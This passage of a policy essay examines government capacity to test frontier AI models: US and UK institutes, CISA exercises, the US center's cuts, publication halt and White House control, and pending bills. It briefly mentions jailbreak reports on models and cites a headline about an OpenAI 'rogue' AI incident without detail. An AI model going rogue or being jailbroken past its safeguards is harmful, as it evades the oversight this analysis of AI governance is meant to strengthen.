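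CISA, the US civilian cyber defence agency, held two tabletop exercises on AI security incidents in 2024, in which officials and company staff talked through a simulated emergency. The first brought together more than 50 specialists. In January 2025 CISA published a playbook that drew on the exercises and explained how companies and agencies could voluntarily share information. The playbook could help officials work out whom to contact, but it didn't give them access to AI models. The Institute for Progress reported that CISA went weeks without access to one such model, Mythos, in the spring of 2026.

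Governments appear to have published very little about exercises on frontier AI since then. A useful exercise would start with an ambiguous report, such as Amazon's jailbreak report, and give the testers a real model and a few hours. The organisers should know in advance how serious the flaw is, so they can score the advice as well as the speed of the response. They should also sometimes use a harmless flaw, because ministers will learn to shut everything down if the danger is always real.

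### Britain's short route to the prime minister

Technical advice can reach the leader more easily in Britain. Jade Leung is both UK AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser, so she can take a finding to him without first going through several departments. In September 2025 the institute appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ as interim director, which probably helps it coordinate with the intelligence services.

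Transformer also notes that the companies' reports on GPT-5.6 and on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that the US center found. This is some evidence that UK AISI would judge severity better in an emergency, although companies don't publish everything that government testers tell them.

Britain has not had to make a decision like the one on Fable, so its arrangement is untested in the kind of decision where the American one failed. Relying on one adviser is also risky, because Leung might be ill, abroad or wrong. The prime minister would need a deputy who could take Leung's place and a second team willing to disagree with her.

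In a crisis over an American model, the British prime minister would have very little authority, even if experts could reach him quickly. The US controls of 12 June applied to every foreign national, so UK AISI's staff would have needed an American licence or an exemption to use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, and it is unclear whether they kept their access. According to Sobhan, European politicians called this American power a "kill switch". Britain would probably have enough expertise in such a crisis, but it might lose access to information about the model.

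### Would a prepared government overreact?

Critics of emergency preparation worry that a government with testers, crisis plans and the power to suspend models will find reasons to use them. They can cite the Fable shutdown as a real example. The Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, argues that the shutdown order hurt cyber defenders, angered Europeans and let Chinese competitors gain ground.

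A government could also use a safety emergency to punish a company or bargain with it. Before the shutdown, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but the company refused to allow their use for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The administration then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. This doesn't prove that officials acted against Fable 5 in bad faith, and they had reopened contact with Anthropic over Mythos in April. But outsiders have good reason to ask for evidence of the threat, and Anthropic says the letter gave no details of it.

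OpenAI's case raised a different possible conflict of interest for the government. Quartz reports that Altman was still discussing a government stake in the company when officials cleared GPT-5.6. A government that may soon own shares in a developer has a financial interest in when the developer releases its model.

Winter and Bullock argue that a well-informed government will need less drastic measures in an emergency. The cases of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 give this some support. Officials learned of a problem with Fable 5 after its release and caused a worldwide shutdown. They saw GPT-5.6 before it was released and asked for a limited launch, which lasted 13 days. But OpenAI also agreed to the request and had better relations with the White House, either of which could explain the milder treatment.

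Their claim is also about what a government *needs* to do. Good information makes a mild response possible, but an official who wants a harsh one can ignore it, as the earlier minister could ignore a test. In the Fable case, the US had expert testers and still used a blunt measure. Preparation therefore reduces the risk of overreaction only if the government also limits its emergency powers and has to explain how it uses them.

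Britain's general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, has limits of this kind. Emergency regulations lapse within seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. An order suspending an AI model could expire even sooner, perhaps after three days unless government testers confirmed the danger in writing. The company could challenge their finding in court. In the earlier example, a three-day limit would cut the expected cost of a mistaken shutdown from 12.6 to 2.1. A full evaluation takes weeks, but a competent team could probably check one reported jailbreak against a few older models in three days if it already had the models and somewhere secure to run them.

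## What happened to US government AI expertise after 2024, and what makes such expertise last?

A testing team can help in an emergency only if it still exists by then. The US center has survived almost two years of an administration that cut the federal workforce and distrusted AI safety as a cause. It still tests models, and it has announced agreements with more companies than it had in 2024. But it has no permanent director, it seems to have published no model assessments since August 2026, and the White House has been taking control of its senior staff.

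### The cuts of 2025

On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. This ended the requirement that developers report on their largest training runs, but it didn't close the AI Safety Institute, as the center was then called.

In February Elizabeth Kelly left as the institute's director, and its staff were not included in the AI summit in Paris. Axios then reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of its programme to revive American chipmaking. Axios called the AI institute "gutted", but its sources were talking about dismissals that had not happened yet.

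The planned cuts threatened the institute because they covered all of NIST's probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires with few rights of appeal. Most of the institute's staff were probationary because the office was only 15 months old. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2025) that closing the institute would do nothing to make American AI companies more competitive.

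By 4 March the institute had escaped the cuts. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) attributes this to pushback from Congress, general support in the technology industry and the technical skills of the staff. Musk was leading the cuts, and his company, xAI, had signed an agreement to work with the institute. There is no public count of how many people left, so the institute may still have lost valuable staff.

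Other federal technology teams did much worse. The General Services Administration closed 18F, which built software for other agencies, on 1 March. Trump had already turned the US Digital Service, a team of technologists in the president's office, into the US DOGE Service. In late February, 21 of its staff resigned together in protest at the new work. Neither team tested frontier models, but a department that loses such people has fewer staff who can understand the findings the center sends it.

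In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). He wanted the center to evaluate commercial AI and promote American innovation while keeping the systems secure. Over the next year its public work focused on comparing Chinese models with American ones.

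### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns became the center's leader, and the White House removed him after four days. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. It is unclear whether Burns left the center altogether, because Mitchell reported that he would and then withdrew the claim.

Chris Fall, a former director of the Energy Department's Office of Science, replaced him. In May the center announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI also continued, but were renegotiated to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Later that month the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the three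 new agreements without giving a reason. The removal made the agreements less transparent, but it isn't evidence that they ended.

Fall resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a department official described his appointment as interim from the start. In a letter to Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna instead cites public reporting that the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall (Khanna, 2026). If the department's account is right, the center's last permanent director was Burns, who served for four days.

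Officials expected to name a successor within weeks, but in November the director of NIST, Arvind Raman, was still running the center too. A permanent director might not have prevented what happened to the center that summer, though Raman also had the rest of NIST to run.

### What did the publication halt cover?

On 9 June 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews. The pause would last while the administration implemented Executive Order 14409, the June order on testing models' cyber capabilities. The center would keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's story.

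Some assessments still came out despite the halt. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), about a Chinese model, appeared on 17 July, just over five weeks after the Journal's report. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, on 23 July and updated it on 12 August. Both assessments contained detailed findings about cyberattacks.

The center kept publishing assessments of Chinese models, although their scope may have narrowed. Khanna cites reports that it had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in these models. The published key findings on GLM-5.2 contain nothing on either subject, and the Kimi K3 assessment covers only cyber capabilities. The omission is surprising because the administration's own AI Action Plan told the center to study Chinese models for Communist Party talking points.

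By November the center had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. That description fits the period since mid-August better than the summer, and it may be too broad even for that period, since in October Scale AI released a chemistry benchmark developed with the center. The center's web page doesn't settle the matter because it is incomplete. In late November, NIST still featured the July assessment of GLM-5.2 there as news but left out the later assessment of Kimi K3.

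No stand-alone report on an American model seems to have appeared since the halt. The center had published few even before then. The best known are its joint evaluations with Britain of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in late 2024.

The directive came amid growing concern that advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, according to Gizmodo. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that numerous agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda, which didn't explain the halt. Concern about misuse is a good reason to withhold some details, such as a working jailbreak or the questions in a biological weapons test, but a poor reason to withhold every result on American models. UK AISI published scores for Mythos Preview in the spring and for GPT-6 Astra in September, so an attacker could learn from the British reports which American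 models were best at hacking.

Members of both parties defended publication. Republican senator Ted Budd argued that open findings help outside researchers. He accepted a role for the NSA in testing, but wanted the center to work with the agency and publish where possible. Khanna worried that the US would lose sight of Chinese models' ability to manipulate people.

The administration was also secretive about its plans for the companies. Semafor reports that it told a handful of technology firms it would not release its framework for voluntary model reviews, and that people in the industry worried other firms wouldn't join a scheme they knew little about. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the scheme a "de facto licensing regime". He objects that secrecy makes government more burdensome, so people who want less regulation also have reason to want the rules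 published.

### From Commerce to the White House

In September 2026 Trump began to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". By 30 September, NIST's long-standing topic page on AI was titled *Super intelligence* (2017). The center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) around the same time. This second renaming seems to have changed little in the duties listed on the center's web page beyond replacing "AI" with "SI".

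The change in who directs the staff matters more. On 12 October The Information reported a plan to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) adds that Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the center six months earlier, according to a senior Commerce official. If so, White House control began at about the time of Burns's removal, and Cairncross was already helping to run the center when he told it to stop publishing.

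In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This may have been the October plan being carried out or a separate arrangement. Neither account shows that the three officials had formally changed jobs.

A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted the center's leaders closer to decisions on AI. The June shutdown of Anthropic's models gives this argument some support, because the center had tested the model but had little influence on the decision. Some people told the Associated Press that being closer to Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

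Critics fear that officials could change or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Britain's arrangement carries less of that risk because, while Jade Leung advises the prime minister, UK AISI keeps its own budget, remains in a ministry and publishes regularly. The American center would be sending senior staff away when it already lacked a permanent director and had largely stopped publishing.

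The earlier example of the minister shows how a testing center's gain in influence could compare with its loss of independence. A test that caught 80% of dangerous models was worth 4.1 to a minister who followed it and nothing to one who ignored it. If the minister has a 20% chance of following a distant center's test, the test is worth 0.8 on average. If moving closer raises that chance to 60%, but political pressure cuts the catch rate to 70%, the test is worth 2.1 when followed and 1.3 on average, so the move is still worthwhile. If pressure cuts the catch rate to 60%, the test is worth almost nothing even when followed.

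It is uncertain whether the center would gain that influence. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The other leaders named in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* run the Federal Trade Commission, the federal personnel office, and research and engineering at the Pentagon, and none of them comes from the center.

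### Dismantled, redirected or sidelined?

| | Change from January 2025 to November 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026; tests of GPT-5.6 that summer | Survived |
| Announced agreements with developers | From two companies to five | Grew |
| Annual appropriation | Up to $10 million for both 2024 and 2026 | Flat |
| Reports on Chinese models | Several from September 2025 to August 2026 | Grew, then apparently stopped |
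| Stand-alone reports on American models | Two joint reports in late 2024, none apparent since the halt | Lost |
| Permanent leadership | Kelly, Burns and Fall gone; an acting head since July 2026 | Lost |
| Independence from the White House | Informal reporting line by November 2026 | Much reduced |
| Number of staff | Some departures, but no published count | Unknown |

The center was under threat in early 2025 but, unlike 18F, was never dismantled. By the summer the administration had redirected it toward competition with China, and that is still a fair description of its work up to the spring of 2026.

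From April to September 2026, the center kept its expertise but had less say in how the government used it. Transformer described the center as "sidelined" in 2026, which fits those months. It had little part in the decisions on Mythos and Fable, lost two directors and had to stop publishing some of its work. But two sources told Transformer that testing and research continued as before, and Paul Christiano, one of the center's best-known researchers, was still head of AI safety in July.

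"Sidelined" has been a less accurate description since October, because the people moving toward the White House may gain influence. The administration has redirected the center a second time, this time by changing whom its leaders report to. This could give ministers better advice, depending on whether the experts can still report unwelcome findings.

### Why Congress closed its own experts

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had most of the formal protections that the American center lacks, yet Congress closed it in 1995. Congress had created the office by law in 1972 to advise it on science and technology. The office belonged to the legislature, so no president could dismiss its staff, and its board had equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. It produced about 750 studies. In its last years it had around 140 full-time staff and cost about $22 million a year, more than twice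 the American center's appropriation even before adjusting for inflation.

Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections after promising to shrink government, and they wanted to start with Congress's own budget. Some of them thought the Office of Technology Assessment leaned toward the Democrats, partly because of its sceptical reports on President Reagan's missile defence plans. Its studies could also take more than a year, which was too long for many votes. Democratic committee chairs had requested most of its work, and they had just lost their posts. Congress stopped funding the office but never repealed the 1972 law that created it.

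Britain's institute had far less protection when Labour took power in July 2024. It was eight months old, had no founding statute and was closely associated with Rishi Sunak, the defeated prime minister. Labour kept it, although the new government was willing to cancel other Conservative technology spending and shelved £1.3 billion of promised computing projects that August. The institute has since continued under Andy Burnham.

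The British institute had political advantages. Labour had supported government testing of AI while in opposition. The companies had agreed to work with the institute, and because it couldn't punish them, they had little reason to lobby for its closure. It was also small and had recruited more than 30 researchers who would have been hard for a new government to replace.

Support from influential people therefore seems to have mattered more than legal form. The British and American AI institutes survived hostile or uncertain moments without statutes because legislators, ministers or companies wanted them. OTA had a statute but lost its most important users in a single election. Three cases can't establish a general rule, and the AI institutes are much younger than OTA was. Industry support also has a drawback, because an institute that needs companies to defend its budget has another reason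 not to offend them.

### Which protections would have helped?

A founding statute would make the center harder to abolish, since a secretary of commerce could not close it by memorandum, but it would not necessarily protect the director or the right to publish. Under the 16 June draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), the commerce secretary would appoint the director through NIST's leadership. The draft sets no fixed term for the director and does not limit the reasons for dismissal. The director "may" publish evaluations but would not have to. The law would therefore not have prevented Burns's removal or the publication halt.

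Another provision would have been more useful in June. The draft would give the director a place in any White House process on AI policy and the power to send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. Officials could still have ignored the center's advice on Fable, but they would have broken the law if they had left its director out of a formal process. The requirement might not have covered an improvised series of phone calls.

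Multi-year funding gives opponents fewer chances to end a program. If a center has a 10% chance of losing its funding each time Congress decides, it has a 59% chance (0.9^5) of keeping it through five annual decisions, compared with 90% if a single decision covers all five years. The actual advantage is smaller because a later government can cancel or withhold the money. Britain's plan to 2029/30 offers some stability, but it is a ministry's spending plan and ministers can revise it. 18F closed even though it earned its income by charging other agencies.

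Job protection would have helped most in February 2025, when the institute's staff were easy to dismiss because they were new. A country that hires quickly to meet an urgent need will have staff in the same position. It could count relevant experience outside government toward the trial period, or require an agency to give reasons before dismissing a technical specialist. Such rules protect individual testers from political retaliation, but they don't require anyone to read what the testers write. They also make it harder to remove a tester who is bad at the job.

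Placing experts outside the executive branch would protect them from the president but leave them exposed to Congress, as OTA was. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has lasted since 1921 and took over some of OTA's work. Only Congress can remove its head, who serves a 15-year term. A small AI team at GAO could check and record the center's work, but companies might be reluctant to give unreleased models to auditors who work for politicians. Independent agencies within the executive branch offer less protection than they used to, because Trump dismissed members of several independent commissions in 2025.

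Keeping several separate teams helps only if the same decision can't stop them all. If three teams each have a 30% chance of closing under a new government and the closures are independent, the chance of losing all three is under 3%. If one president decides for all of them, that chance could be 30%. The NSA, the civilian cyber agency CISA and the center are all in the executive branch, so having several teams protects US expertise less than it would if they were independent. Duplicating work also wastes scarce staff. Some officials believed Executive Order 14409 gave a new group work that the center already did, according to people who spoke to the Journal.

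Reserves of expertise in universities and allied states are harder for one government to shut down. The Kimi K3 assessment used a benchmark of 41 software flaws from Carnegie Mellon University, which can maintain it whatever happens to the center. UK AISI continued to publish results on American models when its American partner did not. The June draft would allow the center to exchange staff with similar institutes abroad, except in adversary countries such as China.

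But neither kind of reserve can fully replace a government team. University researchers rarely have classified information or early access to models, and many depend on federal grants that the same administration can cut. Britain's access to American models depends on the companies that make them and, as the June export controls showed, on the US government. Outside teams are most useful for preserving methods, training people and publishing findings that a government would rather not release.

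### Three bills and an election

The center survived the change of administration, as MeriTalk notes, but Congress has not yet given it a permanent legal basis. Three proposals could change its position.

| Bill | What it would do for the center | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Write it into law for five years and authorise $20 million a year | Through committee on 25 June; no later action known |
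| Great American AI Act | Authorise $100 million, move it out of NIST and have it license outside auditors | Discussion draft; its sponsors are pursuing parts separately |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Appears to create outside audits under the Commerce Department | One sponsor is rewriting it; the other has not agreed to the changes |

The AI Security and Innovation Act is the most modest of the three and has the clearest bipartisan support. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0. Before the vote, the committee adopted a substitute text with what it called conforming and technical changes, then added work on standards for AI agents, research on explaining models' decisions, and assessments of AI that carries out AI research. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists the committee's vote as the last action.

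Money was the main problem. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million a year "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Even the $20 million would only be an authorisation, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

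Under the June draft, the center could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal rules and pay them up to the vice president's official salary of about $290,000, compared with the center's present maximum of $197,200. Obernolte also proposed removing the limit of 15 but withdrew that amendment too. The center would still have no power over companies, and no government could regulate an activity using information about it that companies had given the center. This should encourage companies to be open with the testers, but a regulator that learned of a danger this way might be unable to act on it.

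The Great American AI Act is much broader. The 269-page draft would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish risk assessments and hire auditors, according to Cybersecurity Dive, though Transformer notes that companies would not have to follow their auditors' advice. The draft would also override state AI laws for three years (Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026)). That provision lost the bill the support of most Democrats and left it with almost no chance of passing in this Congress.

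Obernolte's co-author on that draft, the Democrat Lori Trahan, is also rewriting the FRONTIER Act. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, and it would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models, according to Lau and colleagues. Obernolte had not signed on by December. The original is probably the bipartisan bill that Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) described in July. Under that bill, auditors accredited by the Commerce Department would examine the most powerful models. Accrediting them would give the center, or another Commerce office, a lasting function that companies and insurers depend on.

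Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, taking at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a 56–44 Senate majority. Any of these bills that doesn't become law before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The new majority could bring the center's bill to a vote quickly, but would normally need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster. If Trump vetoed the bill, supporters would need about 31 Republicans in a full House and 11 in a full Senate to override him.

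The elections could help the center sooner through oversight and appropriations. Committees can demand its unpublished assessments and ask who ordered the halt. Congress can also attach conditions to the center's funding, such as requiring it to publish a version of each report within 90 days unless the director explains in writing why secrecy is necessary. Trump could veto a spending bill too, but that would mean a fight over everything else in it.

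The main political danger is that the center becomes a Democratic cause. The unanimous committee vote and Budd's letter show that it still has Republican support. If Democrats used it mainly to attack the administration, its Republican supporters might find it harder to defend, and the next Republican majority could defund it, as Republicans defunded OTA in 1995.

### The cost of making experts permanent

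Protections that prevent a president from damaging an institute also prevent the president from fixing it if it works badly. If Congress had passed a detailed statute for the AI Safety Institute in 2024, it might have written that year's tests into law, and a minister would learn very little about 2026 models from 2024's cyber tests. The June draft would handle this sensibly by letting the director define which systems count as frontier models and update the definition as models change.

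The draft is less flexible about the center's purpose, which would be both to measure the risks of AI and to ensure continued American leadership in it. Writing both duties into law would make it harder to separate safety work from national competition later. Anyone who thinks the administration redirected the center harmfully should therefore hesitate before asking Congress to make it permanent in its present form. It would be safer to protect particular functions by law, such as testing models, keeping records and reporting to Congress, and to let the staff choose their methods.

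The draft's five-year limit is a reasonable compromise, since it would make Congress review the center before renewing it. But it would also let opponents close the center in about 2032 by doing nothing, which is much easier than repealing a law. Congress could reduce that risk by keeping the review but letting the center continue unless both chambers voted to end it.
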